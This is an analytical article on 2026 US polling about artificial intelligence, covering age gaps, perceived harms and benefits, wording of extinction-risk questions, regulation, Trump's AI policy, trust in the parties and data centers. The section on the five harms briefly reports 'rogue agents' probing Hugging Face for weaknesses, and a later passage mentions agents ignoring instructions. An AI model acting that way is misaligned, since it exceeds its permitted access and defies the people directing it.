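Opinion worsened between 2025 and early 2026, with little sign of a further decline before the October poll. Quinnipiac's figure was 55% in March and 53% in September. The headline result more likely reflects a view that had settled by spring than a reaction to the autumn's news.

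### Why young adults are more negative

Young adults used to be less worried about AI than adults overall. In 2023, 30% of Gallup's respondents aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 40% of all adults. In 2026, the figures were 47% and 39%. Pew's figures reversed in the same way. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) puts the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited at 55%, up 24 points from about 31% in 2021, when the national figure was 37%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that most of the rise among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among the young has kept rising.

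Most adults under 30 use chatbots, as Pew Research Center also found, and in Navigator's December survey frequent users were far more favorable to AI than other people. Young adults can still be more negative about AI than older adults, even if users are more positive than non-users in both age groups. Suppose 80% of young adults use AI, and 45% of those users and 15% of the non-users call it good. Then 39% of all young adults call it good. If only 40% of older adults use it, but 70% of those users and 35% of the non-users call it good, the total is 49%.

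(Navigator's December survey also found younger people more positive, with 63% of men under 55 favorable. A group that runs up to 54 is mostly people in their thirties, forties and fifties, so this doesn't contradict Pew or Gallup.)

Politics explains little of the age gap. Young adults lean Democratic, but even if every adult under 30 were a Democrat and answered like other Democrats, 63% would call AI bad for society, less than the 65% that Ipsos found. A more realistic difference, with 10 points more Democrats and 10 points fewer Republicans among the young, would account for 1.6 points of the 12-point gap.

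Fear for jobs is the most obvious explanation, since people starting a career have decades of work to lose. In Gallup's figures, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, and the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Generation Z, people born from about 1997, as the most pessimistic about jobs.

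However, CBS News (2026) found in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to foresee job losses, and suggested that familiarity with AI might be the reason. Even in Gallup's data, 75% of young adults expect fewer jobs, compared with 79% nationally and 84% of people aged 45 to 59. Job fears grew at the right time to explain the change, but if they were the main cause, people in their fifties should be the most hostile to AI. Job fears could still matter if young people who expect job losses take them more personally than older people do.

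Distrust of companies fits better. The share of Gallup's young respondents with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, 27% have at least some trust, so young people's trust is both below average and falling, as we would expect if distrust were the cause. But distrust may be just another symptom, since someone who has soured on AI for any reason will probably also say they don't trust businesses with it.

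Older people are also less sure how AI will affect them. In Pew's February survey, 37% of under-30s and 28% of people aged 65 and over expected a negative impact on themselves, but 12% of the younger group and 29% of the older group were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 42% of the younger group and 39% of the older group expected a negative impact, so most of the 9-point gap disappears. Differences in uncertainty can't explain the 12-point age gap in the October poll's question about society, which had no "not sure" option.

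## Reading the answers on harms and benefits

Ipsos asked people to rate the risk that the growth of AI would cause each of five harms and the chance that it would bring each of four benefits. The table shows how many chose the strongest answer, "high risk" or "big chance". The figures come from an ABC News article, which WOND Radio, a New Jersey station, also carries in full.

| Outcome | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
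|---|---|---|---|---|
| *High risk* | | | | |
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | over half | over half | over half |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | over half | over half | over half |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| *Big chance* | | | | |
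| Making everyday tasks easier | 34% | 29% | 33% | 42% |
| US dominance in AI technology | 30% | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| Making people more productive | 20% | small minority | small minority | small minority |
| Creating many new jobs | 13% | 9% | not given | 17% |

### What "high risk" means

People may mean different probabilities by "high risk." One person may use it for a 50% chance and another for a 5% chance, partly because "risk" can cover how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. Most people would call a 5% chance of a plane crash a high risk, but not a 5% chance of rain. Someone could therefore think AI is nearly certain to eliminate jobs but call that a moderate risk, because they expect most of the workers to find other jobs, and call a small chance of extinction a high risk.

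People who say there is a "big chance" of something are mostly judging how likely it is, not how good it would be. The two halves of the table therefore measure different things, and it would be wrong to say that twice as many Americans expect AI to hack computers as expect it to make everyday tasks easier.

Suppose everyone polled thinks AI has a 40% chance of causing some harm and a 40% chance of bringing some benefit. If they call any risk above 30% high, but call a chance big only when it is above 50%, the poll would show that everyone sees a high risk of the harm and nobody sees a big chance of the benefit.

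The different wording probably doesn't explain most of the gap, though. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), people rated risks and benefits with the same word, and 57% called AI's risks for society high while 25% called its benefits high. In the October poll, the five harms average 57% and the four benefits average 24%. (The 57% in that poll who call AI bad for society is a separate result.) The match is partly luck, since a different list would have given different averages, but it suggests that people would still have been gloomy if Ipsos had used one scale for both harms and benefits.

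The table also leaves out the weaker answers. On productivity, 20% saw a big chance and 38% saw little or no chance, so the other 42% gave an answer in between or skipped the question. These figures don't show that 80% of Americans doubt AI will make people more productive.

### The five harms

In the question about hacking, "AI hacking secure computer systems" could mean criminals using AI as a tool, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) breaking in without instructions. People had heard about both by October. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a September article about another poll, links to a report that "rogue agents" from OpenAI had looked for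 weaknesses in Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, two months before a major hack.

Hacking had already happened when respondents rated it, which may be why it came first and why majorities in every party and age group agreed. When Quinnipiac University asked in September which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous agents, so the 73% shouldn't be read as fear of AI acting alone.

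The 65% who saw a high risk to jobs included majorities in every age, party and income group. Evidence on whether AI had affected employment was mixed. In August 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale found that the overall mix of occupations had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Neither study covers 2026, the year of the poll.

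"Many jobs" is also vague. The US has roughly 160 million jobs, so losing 1% of them would mean losing 1.6 million, which plenty of people would call many. Someone can see a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs without expecting mass unemployment, or even a fall in the total number of jobs, since new jobs may replace the old ones.

Overall, 62% of adults saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI. Among adults under 50, 67% did. They are a little more than half of all adults, so the figure for older people must be about 57%. Younger people use AI more, and some may be describing a reliance on it that they have noticed in themselves or their friends.

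There was little research on this, but one medical study looked at a similar question. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Losing a skill is also narrower than losing the ability to make decisions.

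Among the harms with published party figures, inequality divided the parties most. Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to see a high risk, and the margin of error on that gap is at most about 7 points. Similar majorities saw a high risk at every income level. We would expect the poor and the rich to answer differently if they were mainly judging their own prospects, so the answers probably reflect how people think about inequality in general more than their own circumstances. Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decisions, also found that conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, although political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern across a list of 16 worries about AI.

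The evidence on inequality was mixed. A study of about 5,000 customer support workers by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that an AI assistant raised output by about 15% on average, with the largest gains among the least experienced. That narrows the differences between workers in the same job. But if AI replaces workers, a larger share of income goes to company owners, and one September headline was about a $1.2 trillion funding round for OpenAI. YouGov (2026) found in May that young adults were more likely than older people both to expect economic gains that benefit everyone and to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

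Extinction had the fewest "high risk" answers, at 33%. Pollsters asked about it after a month of unusually blunt warnings. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for slowing the development of advanced AI, according to The Express Tribune. The newspaper also describes a separate Public First poll for Politico, in which about half of adults thought that AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

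AI has never caused an extinction, so nobody can calculate the risk from past cases. The evidence consists of smaller incidents, such as agents ignoring instructions, and arguments about what more capable systems might do. Specialists disagree about how much weight to give them.

In the poll, 57% of adults call AI bad for society and 33% see a high risk of human extinction, so at least 24% call AI bad without seeing a high risk of extinction. AI would therefore still have many critics if nobody thought that risk was high.

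### Why 33% is not the share who expect extinction

Other 2026 polls asked about the same danger in different words, and the share of respondents who gave alarmed answers ranged from about a sixth to nearly three-quarters.

| Survey | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, published September 30, adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
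| Public First for Politico, September 13–15, 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| October poll, October 9–13, adults | Risk of human extinction | 33% high |
| The Argument, May 29–June 3, 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely | 27% likely |

Questions about worry get the largest numbers. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a person can say yes while thinking that extinction is very unlikely. People can also take "How concerned are you?" to mean either how much the danger troubles them, given its odds, or how bad the outcome would be if it happened.

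The Public First survey is the most useful for interpreting the October result because it offered several levels of risk. In that survey, 17% chose "almost certain", and 37% chose either that or "significant". The combined figure is 4 points above the October poll's 33%, which is not far outside sampling error, so October's respondents seem to have used "high risk" to mean roughly "significant or worse". If they divided in the same way, about 15% (33 × 17 / 37) would think extinction almost certain. This estimate is rough because the two surveys used different panels and wording.

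Even answers about likelihood need careful reading. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters called extinction from AI likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters called extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. So only about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely ranked AI among their top two issues, hardly more than the share among everyone else. Some of those who didn't may feel that nothing can be done, but others probably don't hold their answer about extinction very firmly.

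In an older YouGov survey, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 70% for nuclear weapons and 25% for an alien invasion. It's hard to believe that a quarter of Americans really expect an alien invasion, so some people must say "somewhat likely" when they mean "I can't rule it out". Some of those who said it about AI must have meant the same.

The time period also matters. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults separately about the risk of extinction within 10 years and within 50. ABC's description of the October question mentions no period, so people who answered "high risk" could have been thinking of the next decade or the next few centuries.

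Few polls ask the public for a percentage. Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for one in 2023, and the median answer to most versions of their question was a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. Many people would call a 5% chance of extinction a high risk. In principle, all of the 33% in the October poll could put the chance at about 5% and consider that high, in which case none of them would expect extinction to happen.

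### The four benefits

The highest share of adults who saw a "big chance" of any benefit was 34%, for making everyday tasks easier. That is low for something many people already use AI to do. Half of adults called AI good for them personally, so at least 16% (50 − 34) said this without seeing a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. Perhaps they find it useful in a small way, enjoy it, or thought the question was about a larger change still to come.

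US dominance in AI technology, at 30%, is an odd item in a list of benefits. A person may expect it and dislike it, or may think that the US is already dominant and that AI's growth would not add to its lead. Among Republicans, 41% saw a big chance of it, compared with 25% of Democrats, a gap that may partly reflect Trump's claim that the US can win an AI race with China.

Respondents were more doubtful that AI would improve productivity. Nearly twice as many saw little or no chance of this as saw a big chance, and only small minorities of every demographic group saw a big chance.

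New jobs came last, with only 13% seeing a big chance of AI creating many and 52% seeing little or no chance, including 60% of Democrats, 54% of independents and 42% of Republicans. The 52% is firmer evidence of pessimism about work than the 65% who saw a high risk of job losses, because "little or no chance" refers to likelihood, so the severity of the outcome can't have inflated it.

### Harms and benefits missing from the lists

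Hacking was the most widespread of the five fears that Ipsos offered. The list did not include false information, loss of privacy or harm to children, and other polls suggest that any of these might have ranked first or close to it. In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83% on privacy and 79% on children's development. Only 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

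Those figures include people who are only somewhat concerned, so they aren't comparable with the October poll's "high risk". But *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll that asked voters about privacy and jobs on the same scale. In that poll, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 13% said it helps, while 56% said it hurts US job creation and 21% said it helps. Some people may have expressed their worries about privacy through the October poll's hacking question, since hacks usually result in stolen personal data.

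The list of benefits also had a gap, since none of the four concerned science or medicine, the subject on which people seem most hopeful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a September poll, describes Americans as optimistic about scientific advances from AI. The headline of YouGov's September survey included the words "many Americans expect big benefits." A reader who saw only the October poll's list might conclude that hardly anyone expects much good from AI, but Ipsos may have left out the benefits people were hoping for.

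A fixed list measures how people react to ideas the pollster suggests. An open question, which asks people to name their own worries, shows what is already on their minds but misses any worry they don't think of at that moment. Someone might never mention hacking in answer to an open question and still call it a high risk when asked about it directly. Percentages from a list are therefore nearly always larger than those from an open question, and the ranking of worries can differ.

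Pew Research Center found that when people who saw high risks explained why in their own words, they most often mentioned the erosion of human skills and connections. The nearest item in the October poll, losing the ability to decide without AI, came third of five. YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold open conversations about AI, and the second most-mentioned topic was the accuracy and bias of information, which was not on the October list. The topic scored 3.5 out of 10 for sentiment, which is rather negative, and 7.4 for engagement, the second highest of any topic. AI also wrote the descriptions of the topics, and grouping the conversations differently might have produced a different ranking.

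### The rise in concern

As far as ABC's article shows, the October poll asked its risk questions for the first time, so any trend has to come from other surveys. YouGov's survey of September 18 to 21 is the closest in date, and YouGov said its results showed that concerns were "rising quickly". Among independents, 45% called the risks of AI very serious, a share between those of Democrats and Republicans. Combining the party results using the party shares in Ipsos's weighting gives a total of about 42% of all adults.

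That is well below the 73% who saw a high risk of hacking three weeks later. If both surveys are about right, about three in ten adults call hacking a high risk but would not call AI's risks as a whole very serious. People apparently find it fairly easy to call a single harm a "high risk".

The increase in concern about extinction since 2023 came from liberals rather than conservatives, as YouGov found. Liberals are about a quarter of adults, so their 19-point rise alone would raise the national figure by about 5 points.

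Fears about jobs were already widespread and have grown less sharply. Gallup (2026) found that 79% expect fewer US jobs, compared with 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. YouGov (2026) found in a February survey that 63% expect fewer jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. Claims that fear of AI is soaring would therefore be more accurate if they specified which fear and which group of people.

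### What experts and economists expect

The October poll asked about "many jobs" lost and "many new jobs" created, while most other polls ask about the total number of jobs. CBS News (2026) found in May that 65% of adults expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, 18% expected an increase and 17% expected no effect. YouGov found that 63% expected fewer jobs and 7% expected more. The news site Semafor reports that 6% expected an increase in Gallup's survey. The October poll's figure for job losses is also 65%, but its question differs from the CBS one and the match is a coincidence.

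AI experts are less worried about job losses than the public. In a Pew comparison published in April 2025, 64% of adults and 39% of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The gap was twice as large on how AI would affect the way people do their jobs, with 73% of the experts and 23% of the public expecting a positive effect.

The experts know more about the technology, but they may not be neutral, since they chose to work on AI and many earn their living from it. They also aren't labor economists, and predicting employment requires knowing how employers, wages and customers will respond. Pew questioned them in 2024, so their answers don't reflect their views of the agents of 2026.

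Economists disagree widely about how much AI will raise productivity. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy gets out of its workers and equipment together, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A year earlier, economists at Goldman Sachs had estimated that widespread use of AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker, which compounds to about 16% over ten years. The two measures aren't identical, but most of the gap comes from different estimates of how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save on each.

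The public's doubts about productivity are therefore more reasonable than they may look, though few people will have reached them through Acemoglu's reasoning. They also fit poorly with the public's other answers. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an Axios and CivicScience survey of more than 7,300 adults from October 1 to 26, in which people expected AI to grow the economy but not the number of jobs. Balara found a milder version of the same pattern, with voters 35 points negative on job creation but only 15 points negative on the national economy.

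To an economist, productivity rises by definition when an economy grows with fewer workers. If 100 people make 1,000 chairs a week and AI lets the factory make the same number with 80, output per worker rises 25%, from 10 chairs to 12.5, even though 20 people have lost their jobs. Ipsos asked about AI making "people more productive", and many respondents may have pictured a person getting more done, or getting lazier, rather than output per hour.

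## Reading the answers on regulation, Trump and the parties

Ipsos also asked people whether the federal government regulates AI enough, whether they approve of how Trump is handling it, and which party they trust more on it.

### Trump's AI policy before the poll

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. In July 2025 his administration published an AI Action Plan that called for fewer federal rules and faster construction of data centers.

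State laws were harder to remove. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from Trump's budget bill. A president can't repeal a state law, so in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws he considered burdensome, and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override many state rules but leave others, such as child safety laws, in place.

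In September 2026 leaders of AI companies themselves asked for regulation. Trump told them to "take a hike", in the words of an Axios report quoted in *Trump Takes Positions at Odds with Voters* (Goddard, 2026). He called the warnings a "hoax" and wrote on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. The White House meeting followed on September 29, along with the "constitution" that he said the companies had signed. The companies agreed to voluntary safeguards and to overseeing their own systems, according to *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Independent. Trump called the deal "morally binding", meaning that no court can enforce it.

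The administration's main argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China will gain the economic and military advantages of the strongest AI. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports that Trump made this case in September while playing down concerns about AI's rapid expansion. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The administration also opposes state laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules are costly to follow, especially for start-ups, which can't afford large legal departments.

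### What "not enough" regulation covers

About two-thirds of adults said the federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI, including 80% of Democrats, 66% of independents and 54% of Republicans. Another 22% said it is doing about the right amount. Most of the remaining 12% or so presumably thought it was doing too much.

The Republican majority is the least certain of the three because it is within the half-sample margin of 5.1 points. The national result is much firmer, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month supports it. Most voters in that poll wanted new AI regulations and thought the Trump administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

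"Not enough" doesn't show which rules people want. Those who chose it may want rules on chatbots for children, or may want the government to approve every new model before its release. The AP-NORC survey of September 24 to 28, in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast, gives a better idea of what people want from the government. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

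The administration's main argument therefore came last among the priorities in that report. That doesn't mean most people reject it, since someone can want to stay ahead of China and still care more about jobs. Republicans gave the competition with China more weight than Democrats did. Labow (2026) points out in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that the parties largely agreed on human control and jobs.

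The October question also doesn't measure what people think of Trump's attempt to limit state laws. Someone who wants a single strict national law could say that Washington does too little and also want to stop states from writing their own. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, hosts a survey with a direct question on this, *TOP MC Trump Relationship to Big Tech topline* (2026). In that survey, 57% said states should be able to pass AI laws, 24% said they should not, and 18% were not sure. Each option came with a reason, which is fair, but the introduction said that Trump had signed an order that "restricts states from enacting" such laws. The introduction overstated what the order could do and mentioned Trump just before respondents answered.

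People who want more regulation don't necessarily expect it to work. In a Fox News poll, 6 in 10 registered voters said the use of AI was moving too fast, but voters had little confidence that the federal government could regulate it properly.

### Republicans who approve of Trump and want more regulation

Overall, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump is handling AI and 30% approved. Disapproval was 92% among Democrats and 75% among independents. Among Republicans, 80% of those who support Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement approved, while the rest were split, with 49% approving and 50% disapproving.

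ABC's article gives no figure for Republicans as a whole, but it says that MAGA Republicans are about six in ten of them, which is enough to calculate one:

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 49% = 48% + 19.6% ≈ 68%

The rounding in "six in ten" makes little difference to the result. The group sizes estimated earlier from the margins of error give a MAGA share nearer 64%, which would raise the total to 69%.

Republicans are about 30% of adults, so they account for about 20 of the 30 points of national approval. MAGA Republicans alone account for about 14 points, nearly half the total, though they are fewer than one in five adults.

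Since 68% of Republicans approve of Trump's handling of AI and 54% say the government regulates it too little, at least about 22% (68 + 54 − 100) must hold both views. Sampling error could lower this minimum by several points, but not to zero. If the two answers were unrelated, the share holding both would be 37% (68% × 54%). Republicans who want more regulation are probably somewhat less pleased with Trump, so a reasonable guess is 22% to 37%.

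This group can't be seen in the national totals alone, because the 30% who approve of Trump on AI and the roughly 66% who want more regulation add up to less than 100% and so need not overlap. But 22% of Republicans is nearly 7% of all adults, so more than a fifth of those who approve must think his government regulates AI too little.

A Republican who wants more AI safety rules may well approve of Trump because they believe he wants them too, or because they don't know what he wants. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters from September 15 and 16, provides some evidence for this. In the survey, 73% of Republicans said they put safety ahead of innovation in AI. When asked which of the two Trump puts first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. Other Republicans who want more rules may approve of Trump because they blame Congress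 for the lack of them.

### Why disapproval of Trump isn't a vote for regulation

Conversely, at least 12% of Democrats (92 − 80) and 9% of independents (75 − 66) disapprove of Trump on AI without saying that the government regulates too little. Together they make up at least about 7% of all adults. So it would be wrong to cite the 67% disapproval figure as the share of Americans who reject light regulation. The regulation question is the right one for that claim, even though its result is almost the same.

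People can disapprove for reasons that have little to do with regulation. They may dislike data centers, which Trump supports, or think he is too close to the companies. In the Tech Oversight survey, 61% said tech companies have too much influence in Washington. Others object to his approach to regulation itself. A teacher in Utah complained to the Associated Press that Trump's policy was to let AI companies "do whatever they want".

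Other respondents are mainly rating Trump himself. In the September AP-NORC survey, 31% approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved, nearly matching his overall job rating of 31% to 69% (AP-NORC, 2026). We would expect such a close match if people with no view of his AI policy fell back on their view of him. The match doesn't prove this, because people would give the same rating to a policy they considered about as bad as the rest of his record. Respondents could also distinguish between issues, since 39% approved of Trump on immigration and only 26% on the economy.

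Republicans do most of the telling apart. The topline that Ipsos (2026) published for a November survey with Reuters covers several issues, five of which appear here:

| Trump's handling of | Republicans approving | Democrats approving | Democrats disapproving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80% | 7% | 87% |
| US foreign policy | 67% | 4% | 93% |
| Iran | 59% | 5% | 92% |
| Cost of living | 50% | 3% | 96% |
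| Inflation | 46% | 3% | 96% |

Republican approval of Trump varies by 34 points across these issues, and Democratic approval by only 4. The 92% of Democrats who disapprove of him on AI are giving roughly the same answer they give on the other issues, so the figure is poor evidence of what they think about AI policy. The 68% approval among Republicans is more informative. They approve of his handling of AI much less than his handling of crime, much more than inflation, and about as much as foreign policy (though the November survey let people answer "don't know", which lowers approval a little).

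The regulation question has less of this problem because it asks about the federal government, not Trump. But Trump runs the executive branch, and some Democrats who say the government does too little would probably not say so under a Democratic president.

### What a "not sure" answer does

Disapproval of Trump's handling of AI was lower in a November Reuters/Ipsos poll than in the October poll, but so was approval. In the November poll, 56% of registered voters disapproved, 11 points fewer than in October, while 26% approved and 18% chose neither side.

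| Survey | Interviews | Approve | Disapprove | Neither answer | Approval among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, likely voters | September 15–16 | 19% | 52% | 29% | 27% |
| AP-NORC, adults | September 24–28 | 31% | 67% | 2% | 32% |
| October poll, adults | October 9–13 | 30% | 67% | 3% | 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | November | 26% | 56% | 18% | 32% |

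Among people who took a side, approval in the last three surveys is 31% or 32%. The surveys show no sign that opinion of Trump's AI policy changed between September and November. Plotting the 67% and the 56% on one line would suggest an improvement that probably never happened. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) is consistent with this, as 57% of adults rated his handling of AI poor and 23% rated it good.

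The September survey of likely voters looks like an exception, at 27%. The explanation is that its unsure respondents were mostly not Democrats:

| Party | Approve | Disapprove | Not sure | Approval among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4% | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Independents | 15% | 50% | 36% | 23% |
| Republicans | 40% | 18% | 42% | 69% |

Leaving out everyone who was unsure removes far more Republicans than Democrats, so the people who remain are too Democratic. To correct for this, suppose that the unsure members of each party would have split like the rest of their party if they had been made to choose. Weighting the last column by the party shares that Ipsos uses (28% Democrats, 42% independents and others, 30% Republicans) then gives:

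0.28 × 4% + 0.42 × 23% + 0.30 × 69% ≈ 31.5%

That agrees with the other surveys. The 69% figure for Republicans is also within a point of the 68% calculated for the October poll. Apparently many Republicans have no opinion of Trump's AI policy but will approve of it if a pollster offers them only two answers.

The same survey shows that people know much less about this subject than about Trump in general. Only 2% were unsure whether they approved of his performance as president, compared with 29% for his AI policy. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, between 3% and 8% of registered voters answered "don't know" on the five issues in the earlier table, compared with 18% who took no side on AI. About 15 points of the October poll's 67% (67 − 52) and about 11 points of its 30% (30 − 19) probably come from people who would have said "not sure" if they could. These estimates are rough because the September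 survey sampled likely voters recruited through web panels.

*‘Just Eye-Popping!’ CNN Data Guru Says ‘Clear Majority of Voters Disapprove’* (Austin, 2026) covers a November 17 segment in which CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, discussed Trump's ratings on AI. "Clear majority" fairly describes the Reuters/Ipsos figures, because 56% disapproved even though respondents could say they didn't know. In the September survey only 52% disapproved, which is 2 points above half and within the survey's 4-point margin of error.

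The AP-NORC and October polls also give a rough comparison of opinion before and after the White House meeting. AP-NORC finished interviewing the day before it, and Ipsos started ten days after. Approval of Trump on AI was 31% before and 30% after, with disapproval at 67% both times. The margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the "constitution" could have moved opinion slightly, but it didn't win many people over.

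### Trust in the parties

In the poll, 26% of adults said they trust the Democrats to do a better job handling AI, 19% said the Republicans, 6% both equally and 49% neither. In April the figures were 19%, 18%, 11% and 51%, so the Democrats' lead grew from 1 point to 7.

The 7-point rise in the Democratic share is well outside the margin of error. Ipsos asked half the sample this question in each of the two months, so the margin of error on the change is at most 4.0 points.

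The change in the lead is closer to the limit. Using the formula for leads and the small correction for weighting, the margin was about 3.5 points in April and 3.8 in October. For the difference between them it is:

√(3.5² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.2 points

The lead grew by 6 points, only slightly more than that. Even this is uncertain because each of the four percentages used to calculate the change could be off by up to half a point from rounding. It is safest to say that more people trusted the Democrats on AI in October than in April, and that their lead over the Republicans probably grew.

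The Republican share went from 18% to 19%, so the Democrats didn't gain at the Republicans' expense. The share answering "both equally" fell by 5 points, more than chance would explain, and the share answering "neither" fell by 2, which could be chance. The simplest reading is that some people who had seen no difference between the parties now preferred the Democrats. However, Ipsos interviewed different people each time, so the totals can't show who switched.

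The results on other issues suggest that AI was not helping the Democrats. The table shows the Democratic lead on every issue in both toplines, calculated from the figures that ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos published in April and Ipsos published in October. A minus sign means the Republicans led.

| Issue | Lead in April | Lead in October | Change | "Neither" in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1 | 7 | +6 | 49% |
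| Reducing corruption | 0 | 9 | +9 | 41% |
| Cost of living | 5 | 14 | +9 | 34% |
| Inflation | 1 | 14 | +13 | 33% |
| Taxes | −3 | 7 | +10 | 32% |
| Iran | 2 | 11 | +9 | 30% |
| Healthcare | 17 | 23 | +6 | 30% |
| The economy | −1 | 9 | +10 | 29% |
| Crime | −14 | −5 | +9 | 25% |
| Immigration | −5 | 2 | +7 | 24% |
| Education | 8 | 14 | +6 | 24% |

The Democrats improved on all eleven issues, by an average of about 9 points on the ten other than AI. Their gains on AI, education and healthcare tied for the smallest. AI is also the only issue on which trust in the Republicans didn't fall. The Democrats' larger lead on AI looks like part of a general movement toward them in 2026, which was weaker on AI than on most issues.

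AI stands out in the last column. Nearly half of adults trusted neither party on it, 8 points more than on corruption, where distrust of politicians is to be expected. The average across the other ten issues is 30%. On the two issues that Ipsos added in October, 35% chose "neither" for Israel and Gaza and 27% for transgender issues.

People might answer "neither" for at least two reasons. Some have heard what both parties say about AI and believe neither. Others don't know what the parties would do, and "neither" is the closest option to "don't know". The second group may be large, because the parties hadn't settled their positions. Cupp argued in a September newspaper column, *Trump on wrong side of AI issue*, that neither party seemed to have a good grasp of where it stood. In early October, Navigator Research also found that many people were unsure or trusted neither party, and that Democrats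 had a small advantage.

In the September AP-NORC survey, only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly 3 in 10 of each said neither was. Among all adults, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. The "neither" share was 10 points higher in the October poll, but 6% of respondents in that poll trusted both parties equally, compared with nearly 2 in 10 in the AP-NORC survey. About 55% of adults in each survey had no preference between the parties, though they split differently between "neither" and "both equally."

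The AP-NORC and Ipsos polls also differ on the Democrats' lead, which was 2 points in the AP-NORC poll and 7 in the Ipsos poll two weeks later. That 5-point gap is within the combined margin of error of about 5 points. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that Republicans had a small edge on AI in a September New York Times/Siena poll of voters. With so many people uncommitted, small differences in wording, sample or timing can change which party leads.

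## Reading the answers on data centers

Ipsos asked about building new data centers in the United States and, separately, about building one in the respondent's own community. ABC News reports that 66% opposed new data centers nationally and 30% supported them, while 72% opposed one in their own community. The national figures add up to 96%, so Ipsos almost certainly didn't offer "neither" as an answer. In its article, ABC doesn't report the share who would support a local data center, which can't be more than 28%.

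### Who opposes a data center nearby

WOND Radio's copy of the article gives the local result by party, age and place.

| Group | Oppose a data center in their community |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 81% |
| Independents | 76% |
| Republicans | 58% |
| Adults under 30 | 80% |
| Adults 65 and older | 69% |
| Rural residents | 78% |
| Suburban residents | 72% |
| Urban residents | 69% |

The Republican majority of 58% stays above half even after subtracting the half-sample margin of error of 5.1 points. The 11-point age gap is also probably real. If about 600 respondents were 65 or older, the gap's margin of error is about 6.5 points, or 9 if only half the sample answered.

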